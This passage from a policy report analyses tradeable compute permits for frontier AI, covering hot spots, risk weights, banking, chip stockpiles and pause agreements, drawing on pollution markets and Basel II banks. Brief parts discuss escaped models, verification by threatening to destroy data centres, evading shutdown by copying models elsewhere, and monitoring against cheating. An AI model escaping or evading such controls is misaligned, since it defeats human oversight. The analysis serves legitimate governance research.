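Alder sells 8 permits, Birch buys 1 and Cedar buys 7. Because Cedar is four times as risky as the others, total risk rises by 21 (−8 + 1 + 28). If Alder were the riskier one by the same factor, the same trades would lower total risk by 24 (−32 + 1 + 7), so trading would reduce risk as well as the cost of meeting the cap.

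Economists call a risky buyer such as Cedar a hot spot, a place or firm where trading concentrates harm although the capped total is unchanged. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, distinguishes hot spots from unfairness. Climate change hurts hot and poor countries most, but a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so carbon trading creates no hot spots of climate damage. An AI disaster could harm everyone equally and still involve a hot spot if one developer's compute was more likely than others' to cause it.

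Nobody has measured whether the riskiest AI developers would buy permits or sell them. As noted earlier, developers that see little danger tend to bid high, and they may also spend little on safeguards. But the largest buyers might instead be established companies with good security and a lot to lose, and the sellers might be struggling firms that have cut their safety staff. In a close race, optimism about risk probably has the stronger influence on who buys.

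### When the danger depends on how much one developer has

Trading can also let a developer acquire enough compute for a dangerous training run, even if all developers are equally careful. If such a run needs 35 units, Cedar could carry it out after trading but not under equal cuts.

Weisbach describes the same problem with a toxic chemical. Two factories can each safely emit 50 units, but after trading one emits 75 and the other 25. The trade endangers the first factory's neighbours and doesn't help the second's, who were already safe. American environmental law uses trading almost everywhere, but not for hazardous waste or, in general, for hazardous air pollutants. In 2005 the EPA tried to let power plants trade mercury emissions. Mercury becomes much more dangerous as exposure rises, and medical groups sued because they feared local concentrations. A court struck the rule down in 2008.

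A lower danger line can reverse the result. If a dangerous run needed only 25 units, all three developers could carry one out under equal cuts, but only Birch and Cedar could after trading. Whether concentration is harmful therefore depends on where the line is, which regulators may not know.

### What risk weights cost

Christoph proposes risk weights for AI that would make riskier developers surrender more permits per unit of compute. Environmental economists use a similar device called a trading ratio. If Cedar's compute is four times as risky as Alder's, Cedar has to buy four of Alder's permits to use one more unit of compute.

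To hold total risk at 180, the regulator issues 180 permits. Alder and Birch surrender one for each unit of compute they use, and Cedar surrenders four. The permits sell for $14.4 million each, so Cedar pays $57.6 million per unit of compute. Alder cuts 14.4 units, Birch 7.2 and Cedar 9.6, at a total cost of $432 million.

Equal cuts achieved the same total risk for $450 million. Trading with weights saves only $18 million compared with equal cuts. Trading without weights seemed to save $180 million, but most of that saving came from accepting more risk.

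The saving is small in this example because the developers' costs per unit of risk were already fairly close under equal cuts, so there was little to gain from moving cuts between them. Cedar's last unit cost $60 million to cut but removed four units of risk, or $15 million per unit of risk, compared with $10 million for Alder and $20 million for Birch.

If Alder is the risky developer, weighting permits by risk and saving money both shift cuts toward Alder. Under equal cuts, Alder pays $2.5 million per unit of risk removed, while Birch pays $20 million and Cedar $60 million. With weights, Alder cuts 14.4 units, Birch 1.8 and Cedar 0.6. Total risk is again 180, but the cost falls from $450 million to $108 million. A study that measured only developers' costs could not distinguish this case from one in which another developer is the risky one, because those costs are the same in both.

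But weights do not prevent a single developer from accumulating too much compute. In this second case, Birch uses 38.2 units and Cedar 39.4, so each could carry out the 35-unit run.

### Zones, ceilings and rising permit requirements

Regulators can restrict trading more simply by using zones. Weisbach describes zones within which firms may trade only with others whose pollution does similar harm. In 2021, for example, the US EPA put 12 states in one zone for nitrogen oxides because their pollution was pushing other states over air-quality limits, and left out nine states whose pollution was not doing so. Smaller zones group firms by harm more precisely but have fewer traders. An AI zone might contain only one company, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

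Another method is to block any trade that would push pollution above a set level at any location. For air pollution, officials have to model where the emissions allowed by each trade will go. The order of trades can matter too, since two trades may each stay within the limit alone but exceed it together. A ceiling on each AI developer's compute would be easier to run, because the regulator would only have to check how many permits the buyer already had.

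A regulator could also require more permits per unit as a developer gets larger. Weisbach suggests this for companies that collect personal data, where one very large collection may be more dangerous than several small ones. In the three-developer example, the rule might require one permit for each of a developer's first 30 units and three for each unit after that.

The table compares these rules when Cedar is four times as risky as the others.

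| Rule | Alder's compute | Birch's compute | Cedar's compute | Cost of cuts | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 30 | 30 | 30 | 450 | 180 |
| Free trade | 22 | 31 | 37 | 270 | 201 |
| Trade with a ceiling of 34 units | 24 | 32 | 34 | 300 | 192 |
| Cedar in a separate zone | 26.7 | 33.3 | 30 | 433 | 180 |
| Risk weights | 25.6 | 32.8 | 30.4 | 432 | 180 |
| Three permits per unit above 30 | 24 | 30 | 32 | 420 | 182 |

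*Costs are in millions of dollars.*

The ceiling prevents the 35-unit run and keeps five-sixths of the saving from trade, but it does little about Cedar's weaker safeguards. Putting Cedar in a separate zone costs only about $1 million more than using risk weights, and the regulator has to know only that Cedar is different, not that it is exactly four times as risky.

The rising requirement does almost as well without any assessment of Cedar, but only because the riskiest developer in this example also wants the most permits. It would not reduce the risk from a small, reckless developer.

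### Why weighted trading can disappoint

Weighting permits by damage can make a permit market worse, even when the weights are accurate, if abatement costs more than the regulator expected. Fowlie and Muller (2019), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources*, found this in a large American pollution market, where abatement cost more than expected and ordinary trading served society better than damage-weighted trading would have. A damage-weighted tax did not have this weakness.

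The three-developer example shows how this can happen. Suppose each unit of risk causes $14.4 million of expected harm, which makes the weighted cap of 180 ideal if costs are as predicted. Weighted trading then prevents 21 more units of risk than ordinary trading, avoiding about $302 million of expected harm for an extra $162 million. If every cut costs twice as much as predicted, the developers make the same cuts as before under each scheme, but the extra cost of weighted trading rises to $324 million, which is more than the expected harm it avoids.

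Ordinary trading does better because it lets total risk rise to 201 units, which happens to be less wasteful when cuts are so expensive. A tax of $14.4 million per unit of risk would do better than either scheme. Developers would cut half as much as they would if cuts cost what was predicted, total risk would be 210 units, and the combined cost of cuts and harm would be about $194 million lower than under ordinary trading.

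This argument depends on each unit of risk doing the same harm. It does not justify letting a developer reach 35 units if that could cause an irreversible disaster, however expensive the cuts are.

### The damage from sulphur trades

The sulphur dioxide market traded every ton one for one, although a ton did more harm near a large city than in a thinly populated area. Chan and colleagues estimated how this affected health in 2002. They compared actual emissions with a case in which each generating unit emitted only the amount covered by its own allocation and any saved allowances it used that year.

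Total emissions were 10.2 million tons with or without trading, but trading increased health damage by $2.1 billion and caused an estimated 386 more deaths. Plants west of the Mississippi had sold allowances to plants in the more crowded Midwest and East. Damage rose by 5–10% in most of Maryland and parts of Pennsylvania and Virginia, but by 1.8% nationally.

The eastern plants resembled Cedar because their emissions were more harmful and more expensive to cut. Most low-sulphur coal came from western mines, so eastern plants paid more to have it delivered.

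The estimate of the extra damage depends on how one values a life and how deadly one assumes the particles are. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from $0.75 billion to $3.4 billion, but trading increased the damage in every version Chan and colleagues tried.

They found a different result when they compared trading with a uniform emission standard. In this comparison, trading reduced health damage by $170 million and saved about 25 lives, on top of the $200 million cost saving described earlier. The comparison covered only the coal-burning units in their cost estimate and held those units' combined emissions fixed. It therefore left out most of the harm from the units' allowance purchases, because many of the allowances came from cleaner plants elsewhere.

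Subtracting the $2.1 billion from the $200 million does not show that the market did more harm than good, because the two figures cover different sets of plants and compare trading with different policies. Chan and colleagues warn against this subtraction, but they recommend trading ratios that reflect differences in damage.

Weisbach views the sulphur market more favourably. Citing reviews from 2000 and 2005, he writes that it did not create the hot spots people had feared, because the most worrying Midwestern plants were old and cheap to replace. Those fears were mainly about acid rain in particular parts of the East. Chan and colleagues provide better evidence on total harm, because they traced each plant's emissions to the people who breathed them.

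### Markets where trading did not raise the damage

Between 2003 and 2008, a market in nitrogen oxide permits covered 1,769 generating units in the Midwest and the East each summer. In *Benefits, Costs, and Distributional Outcomes in an Environmental Market*, Deschenes and Weber (2025) estimated how much the market changed each unit's emissions. Most units emitted less, but some emitted more. The cuts cost $413 million, and making every coal unit cut by the same percentage would have cost about six times as much.

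The health benefits from cleaner air were nevertheless similar under both policies. The harm a plant caused was almost unrelated to its cost of cutting emissions, so trades that increased the damage roughly offset trades that reduced it. The estimated saving is less certain. Deschenes and Weber inferred each plant's costs from how much it cut emissions, so a plant that ignored the permit price for reasons other than cost would look very expensive to clean up.

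Los Angeles has had a nitrogen oxide market since 1994. *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2011) compared plants in the market with similar Californian plants that still followed ordinary rules. Plants in the market emitted about 20% less, and the reductions did not differ significantly with the income or ethnicity of the neighbourhood.

Later research on the same market accounted for where the wind carried the pollution. Mansur and Sheriff, in *Do Pollution Markets Harm Low-Income and Minority Communities?*, found that trading benefited every demographic group, though white and richer residents did better than others. Deschenes and Weber cite another study in which Black residents gained relative to white residents and Hispanic residents lost.

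The Los Angeles market also shows that a government may give up a cap when permits become too expensive. During California's electricity crisis, power plants generated more electricity and needed more permits. The price rose from about $2,000 a ton in January 2000 to more than $120,000 in March 2001. Regulators then removed 14 power producers from the market and let them pay $15,000 for each ton above their allocation. Frontier developers might win a similar exemption if a breakthrough suddenly made compute much more valuable.

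### The carbon market that also affects local air

California's carbon market, which opened in 2013, resembles a compute cap more closely. Its permits cover greenhouse gases, which do the same climate damage wherever they come from. CalEPA's *Environmental Justice Options in California's Cap and Trade Program* (2025) explains that the local objections concern other pollutants from the same chimneys. One plant may emit far more soot per ton of carbon than another, just as one developer may create far more danger per unit of compute.

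Hernandez-Cortes and Meng estimated in *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?* that California's carbon market reduced greenhouse gases, fine particles and nitrogen oxides by 3–9% a year between 2012 and 2017 at industrial plants that faced no other carbon rules. The gap between disadvantaged and other communities in exposure to these plants' pollution narrowed by 6–10% a year. *California's GHG Cap-and-Trade Program* similarly found that plants upwind of minority communities did not release more toxic chemicals, and that those communities' exposure to the chemicals fell relative to others'.

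*Benefits and Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Limits on Disadvantaged Communities*, by the state agency OEHHA, also found progress, with disadvantaged communities gaining the most from falling emissions, but a wide gap remains. After the state extended the market under the name Cap-and-Invest, CALÓ News reported that environmental justice groups still think it does too little. Resources for the Future's *How Would Facility-Specific Emissions Caps Affect the California Carbon Market?* examined adding a limit for each plant, which would work like the ceiling on each developer in the table.

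Most of this Californian research is about who breathes the pollution, so it offers less evidence on whether trading raised total harm. Together with the sulphur and nitrogen oxide results, it suggests that hot spots are possible but not inevitable. Whether they form depends on which firms find it expensive to cut emissions, and AI regulators cannot learn from power plants which AI firms would find it expensive to cut risk.

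They would also have less information. An article for the Cato Institute describes how researchers calculated the damage from another ton of each of six pollutants at 10,000 American sources, then worked out a trading ratio for each pair of sources. They could do this because scientists can model how pollution spreads and count the people who get ill. Nobody has comparable data on how often frontier models cause disasters.

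### Banks that estimated their own risk weights

Bank regulators have already used risk weights on a large scale. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany adopted in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate gave the loan a lower risk weight, so the bank needed less capital for it.

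Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether the banks were making honest estimates. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so two banks could lend to the same company in the same year under different rules. Both had to estimate the company's chance of default, but only one could reduce its capital requirement by giving a low figure.

Banks under the new rules reported default probabilities 22–29% lower for the same company, which reduced the capital requirement for a typical loan by 12.5–17.5%. The gap between reported probabilities and actual defaults was much larger. If requirements had reflected actual defaults, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

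Several details suggest that this was more than bad luck. The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, so they probably knew the real risk. The understatement was worst at banks short of capital, and where the rules gave banks the most discretion. It was also concentrated in new loans, where it was harder to spot than if banks had lowered their estimates for existing customers on the day the rules changed.

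A similar error would greatly weaken the cap in the three-developer example. If the regulator set Cedar's weight 15% too low, at 3.4 instead of 4, the 180 permits would allow a true risk of about 200, almost as high as with no weights. If Cedar's true weight were 76% higher than its official one, the developers would need only 171 permits to train as much as they liked, so the cap of 180 would have no effect and total risk would return to 240.

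Christoph wants independent evaluators to set the weights, which should help. But German banks also faced outside checks, because supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it. Some banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors could not easily tell whether an assumption was honest or just convenient for the bank. AI evaluators would have a similar problem if they depended on developers for access and technical explanations.

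If insurers covered frontier developers, a regulator could check each developer's risk weight against its premium and investigate when a developer with a low risk weight paid a high premium. But premiums would be a weak guide to the risk of disasters that no insurer would have to pay for in full.

Behn and colleagues also discuss the theory that a crude rule can work better than a sophisticated one when regulators cannot detect manipulation. An AI regulator might therefore use only two or three risk weights, based on facts that inspectors can check, such as whether anyone can download the model. Crude weights would miss many real differences between developers, but developers would find it harder to argue for a cut of a few per cent in their weight each year.

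Low weights can also shift business towards the firms that are best at getting them. The large German banks that used their own models increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the old rules. In a permit market, a developer with a more persuasive safety team could end up with more compute than an equally risky rival.

### Why trading is rare outside environmental law

Weisbach asks why governments let firms trade so many environmental obligations and so few of other kinds. Most of his conditions for trading to work well, such as accurate measurement and many traders, appear earlier in this report. He adds that traders should be well informed and that people should have no strong moral objection to trading.

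Carbon dioxide meets all of these conditions. A permit market for frontier AI would clearly not have many traders, and the harm would probably depend on who causes it.

He thinks trading is rare partly because a market costs money to design and run, and many other regulations have too little at stake to justify the expense. That would not rule out a market for AI, where the possible harm is enormous. He also thinks some areas of law lack trading only because nobody has tried it yet. So the absence of permit markets elsewhere is weak evidence against one for AI.

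His other reasons are more serious for AI. Hot spots may be more common outside environmental law, and trading may conflict with the reason for regulating. If the government regulates because people do not understand a risk, it should not assume that their trades will make anyone better off. Frontier developers disagree widely about how dangerous their models are, and selling a permit does not show who is right.

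Weisbach's banking example is close to AI. Banks with more capital than they need could sell credits to banks with too little, which would keep average capital up but leave some banks weak. This might be acceptable, because strong banks can rescue weak ones and have done so profitably, as when a group of them took over the failing hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. A careful AI developer has no equally reliable way to rescue the public from a careless one, so extra safety at Alder does not help if a model escapes from Cedar.

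Weisbach is more hopeful about workplace safety, where safer employers could sell credits to more dangerous ones. The estimated cost of American safety rules ranges from about $100,000 to $78 billion per life saved, so spending the same money where safety is cheapest could save many more lives. But workers often do not know how dangerous their jobs are, and the employers buying credits may be those whose staff have the least power to demand higher pay. Weisbach suggests publishing the trades and setting a minimum level of safety that every employer must meet, even if it buys credits. The minimum would matter more in AI because most of the people a frontier developer puts at risk have no dealings with it, so they cannot respond to published trades as workers can, by asking for a raise or leaving.

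## Whether a cap postpones risk instead of reducing it

Even if trading leaves each year's total risk unchanged, a cap can push risk into later years. Developers can wait for better algorithms, save permits or stock up on chips, and a government under pressure can loosen the cap. The delay lowers risk only if people use the time to make AI safer.

### How better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

If better methods triple efficiency in a year, a cap of 90 units allows as much capability as 270 units did before. To hold capability constant, the regulator would have to cut the cap to 30, and to 10 the year after if efficiency tripled again. In general, if efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year:

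cap after n years = original cap ÷ gⁿ

Nobody knows *g* precisely. One way to estimate it is to choose a level of capability and measure how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach it falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* used this method and got 60 with one set of weights, though its overall estimate is 20. The method can be very inaccurate when there are few models to compare. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Over a year, that pace would compound to a 240-million-fold improvement.

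Other researchers fit a statistical model to compute, release dates and test scores, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does. Such models often assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead ran experiments that removed improvements from small models to measure how much each improvement had contributed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four earlier estimates, giving most weight to the falling cost of running models.

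| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Cap needed after one year | Cap needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Not given | 43 | 9.7 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | 36 | 5.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2–50× | 15 | 0.4 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 9 | 0.09 |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× | 4.5 | 0.01 |

*The original cap is 90 units.*

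The estimates do not all measure the same thing. MIRI's covers catching up with capabilities that another model has already reached, which is easier than reaching them first. The choice of estimate matters a great deal for a cap. If the regulator cut the cap to a third of its previous level each year while efficiency rose tenfold a year, the capability it allowed would still more than triple annually.

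A fixed cap on compute would still slow progress considerably. The compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If efficiency also triples each year, the combined growth is 15-fold a year. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when compute multiplied by efficiency reaches 1,000 times today's level. Developers would get there in about two and a half years without a cap, and in a little over six with compute fixed. If efficiency instead rises tenfold a year, the cap delays them by only about 1.2 years, from 1.8 years to three.

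### Whether efficiency would keep rising under a cap

These calculations assume that algorithms would improve as fast under a cap as without one, but results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest they might improve more slowly. In small models, all the improvements they tested together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. By extrapolation, they estimated a 3,360-fold saving since 2012 at the compute notable models typically used in 2023, which was well below what the largest models used. Two changes accounted for 88% of that saving on a logarithmic scale: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. Both save more compute as models get larger. If that is typical, a cap that stops models from growing would also slow the measured gains in efficiency and make new methods of this kind harder to discover.

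The extrapolation is long, though, from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP to around 10²² FLOP. The experiments also included no innovations after 2023 and did not test better data, which Epoch AI thinks has produced much of the recent progress. Developers can probably keep improving their data under a cap, and a permit price would give them another reason to do so.

A small hidden cluster could also do less if the largest efficiency gains are available only to large training runs. As noted earlier, 16 H100 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If training efficiency rose tenfold a year at every scale, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about two days. With a threefold annual rise, they would need about two months. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that limits on compute would become unworkable if a single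 consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He would restrict some AI research as well as compute, because governments could otherwise hold AI back for only a few months.

Efficiency gains could also speed up if AI systems did the research. Tadepalli models when this would cause progress to keep accelerating even with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so a cap might prevent an acceleration that the model predicts. But a cap on training alone would leave developers free to run as many AI researchers as their chips allowed.

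### Saving permits for one large run

Banking usually makes a pollution market cheaper, because firms can cut more in years when cutting costs less. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar face a cap of 90 units in each of two years, and cutting costs twice as much in the second. Without banking, they pay $270 million in the first year and $540 million in the second. With banking, and ignoring interest, they use 80 units in the first year and 100 in the second, and pay $720 million in total, which saves 11%. Banking also protects against sudden shortages. The Los Angeles market did not allow it, so power plants had no saved permits to draw on when prices soared in 2000.

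A unit of training compute can become more dangerous with time, because better algorithms get more capability from it, whereas for a pollutant that builds up over decades, it hardly matters whether a firm emits a ton this year or next. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, a permit saved for that year allows as much capability as three would have at the start, so developers would want to save permits even if they expected no change in costs. If the regulator also cut the cap from 90 to 30 during that year, 60 saved permits would be twice the new cap. The regulator could prevent this by making each saved permit cover two-thirds less compute when the cap falls by two-thirds.

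A larger worry is that a developer will save permits for a single very large run. The table shows how large a run Cedar could do in the fifth year if it received 30 permits a year, bought none and saved as many as the rules allowed.

| Rule | Cedar's largest run | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No banking | 30 units | Permit prices can jump or collapse at the end of a year |
| Permits last two years | 60 units | Developers may rush to use permits about to expire |
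| Unlimited banking | 150 units | Old permits can overwhelm a tighter cap |
| Unlimited banking, at most 35 units per run | 35 units | Cedar could carry out four such runs in one year |

Only the limit per run reliably prevents a large run. Under a ban on banking, Cedar could still buy its rivals' permits and use all 90. The limit has to count later training of the same model, or Cedar could use 35 units in December and another 35 in January. Combining the limit with permits that last two years would keep some of the savings from banking and stop a large stock of permits from building up. But the regulator would have to lower both the limit and the cap as algorithms improved.

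### Chips that pile up during a pause

Developers can also stockpile computing capacity under a cap. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Suppose developers own enough chips for 120 units of training a year, but a cap limits them to 90 and they use the remaining capacity to serve customers. If their total capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and the government lifted the cap after two years, they could jump from 90 units of training a year to 750.

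Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the AI Futures Project's plan for a US-China treaty could postpone risk instead of reducing it. The plan holds back software from about 2030 but lets compute grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an AI-driven burst of research about five times as fast. On that estimate, a burst that would have taken a year without the treaty would take about two weeks if the treaty collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Companies would also know of powerful algorithms that the treaty had stopped them from using.

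How much this matters depends on the risk without a treaty. If catastrophe was already 99% likely, a faster burst could add little risk. If the risk was 10%, partly because a shortage of compute would have prevented any burst, the build-up of chips could create most of the danger.

The AI Futures Project's answer is to make each country able to destroy the other's compute. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them permission to continue. If one country broke the treaty, the other could shut down or destroy the violator's data centres before the violator gained much.

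Forethought doubts that threatening to destroy a violator's data centres would work. A few days' delay in detecting a violation might be too long, and the violator could copy its models elsewhere before losing its data centres. The threat may also not be credible, because if the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. Both countries also keep some older chips in storage, and the United States has most of them, so if both lost their data centres, China would have about a tenth of America's compute instead of about half. To prevent rapid rebuilding, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the economy.

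Forethought would start the other way round, by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and larger models that reason in readable text may be easier to control than smaller ones that don't. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall and still broadly supports the plan.

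The argument from reversibility is persuasive when applied to permits. A cap on both training and chip production would, if it ended, leave less unused compute available for training than a cap on training alone. A government with only a training cap could raise it in small steps instead of lifting it all at once, if it was still in control when the cap ended.

### How long a pause agreement might last

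A growing stock of chips can also weaken an agreement while everyone obeys it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because at first 81% of its progress comes from copying, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

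The number of chips keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner. It takes 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts two years in, which leaves the other country less time to notice and respond.

Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating unattractive but cheap enough for both countries to accept. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret project, and *w* the months available to respond. Then cooperation is possible only if some *m* satisfies:

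ξ/w ≤ m ≤ G/η

Here ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat, *G* is what a country gains from cooperating instead of racing, and η is the cost of monitoring per unit of *m*. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1.0 and successful cheating 3.2. These values give a *G* of 1.5 and a ξ of 0.383, and η is 27. The two limits meet at month 18.9 of the pause, when *w* is 6.89 months. After that, deterring cheating takes more monitoring than either country will pay for.

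| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting AI development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

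The values in the example are invented, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan also assumes a 36-month pause, an immediate response to cheating, no false alarms and a fixed 12 months in which to answer cheating by the leader. If the leader's growing compute shortened that period too, cooperation could end at month 12.4. The model treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in the simulation the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting. Cheating can be deterred in this model even when detection is far from certain. At the start, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time.

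Gan assumes that each country would gain by cheating if the other obeyed. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, thinks this may be too pessimistic. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% if neither country rushes and 50% if one does. A country that believes those figures may prefer to hold back if its rival does, even without a threat of punishment. But a government that doubts the danger might rush anyway.

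The model's numbers are invented, but it still gives a good reason to limit chips as well as training. If compute stopped growing, the time available to respond would stop shrinking. The AI Futures Project's pause, with AI at the level of top human experts, would last five years, far longer than cooperation lasts in any version of the model in the table.

### When delay makes AI safer

The case for delay is that safety research takes time, even when AI systems do most of it. Carlsmith argues that people who admit a slowdown might be necessary for survival, but reject any slowdown, in effect plan to die in the cases where it is necessary. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later level of capability by 64%. If the two countries in the model race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A one-year mutual pause lowers it to 27%, and a two-year pause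 lowers it to 7%.

Waiting also has a cost, because people continue to use models that may already be dangerous. Let *h* be the monthly hazard from existing models when a pause begins, *H* the total hazard still to come and σ the rate at which safety research reduces it. In the simplest version of the model, a pause lowers total risk if:

σ × H > h

With Gan's figures for one country at the start of the dangerous period, the first month of a pause removes about 0.11 of later hazard and adds only about 0.002. But this result assumes that safety research works, because Gan set σ so that a year's pause would cut a 75% risk to 40%, a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project. If researchers can learn little about advanced AI until they have it, σ may be close to zero during an early pause, which would then postpone the danger without reducing it.

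That is one reason to slow down later, when researchers have better models to study and to help them. The AI Futures Project prefers this timing because the risk of going too fast is also greatest then. Gan finds an exception when a foreign rival keeps racing. In that case, a ceiling on monthly risk that slows the leader late raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the rival can catch up when AI is most dangerous. Spreading the delay more evenly, by limiting capability research to 5% of compute and giving 25% to safety, lowers the chance to 41%.

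All these figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once one country's AI outperforms the best human experts. If each country's development instead stays dangerous until its own AI reaches that level, a two-year mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% in a race. A permit scheme would therefore do more good if it also paid for safety research and shared the results abroad, since raising the price of training does not by itself produce safety knowledge.

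### What happened when Europe changed its cap

A cap meant to last for years also has to survive mistakes and changes of government. The European carbon market began in 2005 with too many permits because governments relied on companies' forecasts of their own emissions. When the first figures for actual emissions came out in 2006, the permit price fell by about half within weeks. Firms could not carry permits into the next phase, so unused permits were almost worthless by the end of 2007.

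The second phase let firms bank unused permits for later years, which kept the price above zero but preserved the surplus. After the financial crisis, factories produced less and needed fewer permits. By 2013 they had saved about 2 billion permits, more than a year's worth of emissions, and the price had fallen below €5. The European Union first postponed the sale of 900 million permits, then created the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. When firms hold more than 833 million unused permits, some of the permits due for auction go into the reserve instead. A later rule cancels permits in the reserve if it grows too large.

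An AI cap could fail in the same way after a collapse in investment. If the three developers used only 60 of their 90 annual permits for two years, they could save 60 permits and carry out 150 units of training in the third year. An automatic reserve would remove part of the saved permits without a new law. But Europe took about ten years from the financial crisis to put one into operation, which would be far too slow for AI, so the reserve would have to exist from the start.

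A fixed cap also cancels out voluntary restraint. Suppose Alder trains 5 units less for safety reasons and sells the permits. The price falls from $18 million to $10.5 million, and Birch and Cedar use 5 units more between them. Total training is still 90. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another. Under quotas that nobody could trade, Alder's restraint would have reduced the total.

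Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, explained that Europe's new rules would temporarily weaken this effect. An extra cut leaves more permits unused, so the reserve takes in more and some are eventually cancelled. If a reserve removed 24% of the surplus each year, about 56% of an extra cut would have left the market after three years. A cut made after the surplus had disappeared would free permits for someone else. A careful AI developer could avoid the problem by returning its spare permits to the regulator, but it would lose the money from selling them while its rivals kept theirs.

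Governments under pressure loosen caps as well as tighten them. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the European Union decided to raise €20 billion for its energy plans by selling carbon permits, some of them earlier than scheduled. Selling a carbon permit a few years early may do little harm if fewer are sold later. An AI regulator that sold permits early during a breakthrough would allow the extra training when it was most dangerous. A law could let the regulator tighten the cap quickly but require a long delay before any increase, though a later government could repeal the law.
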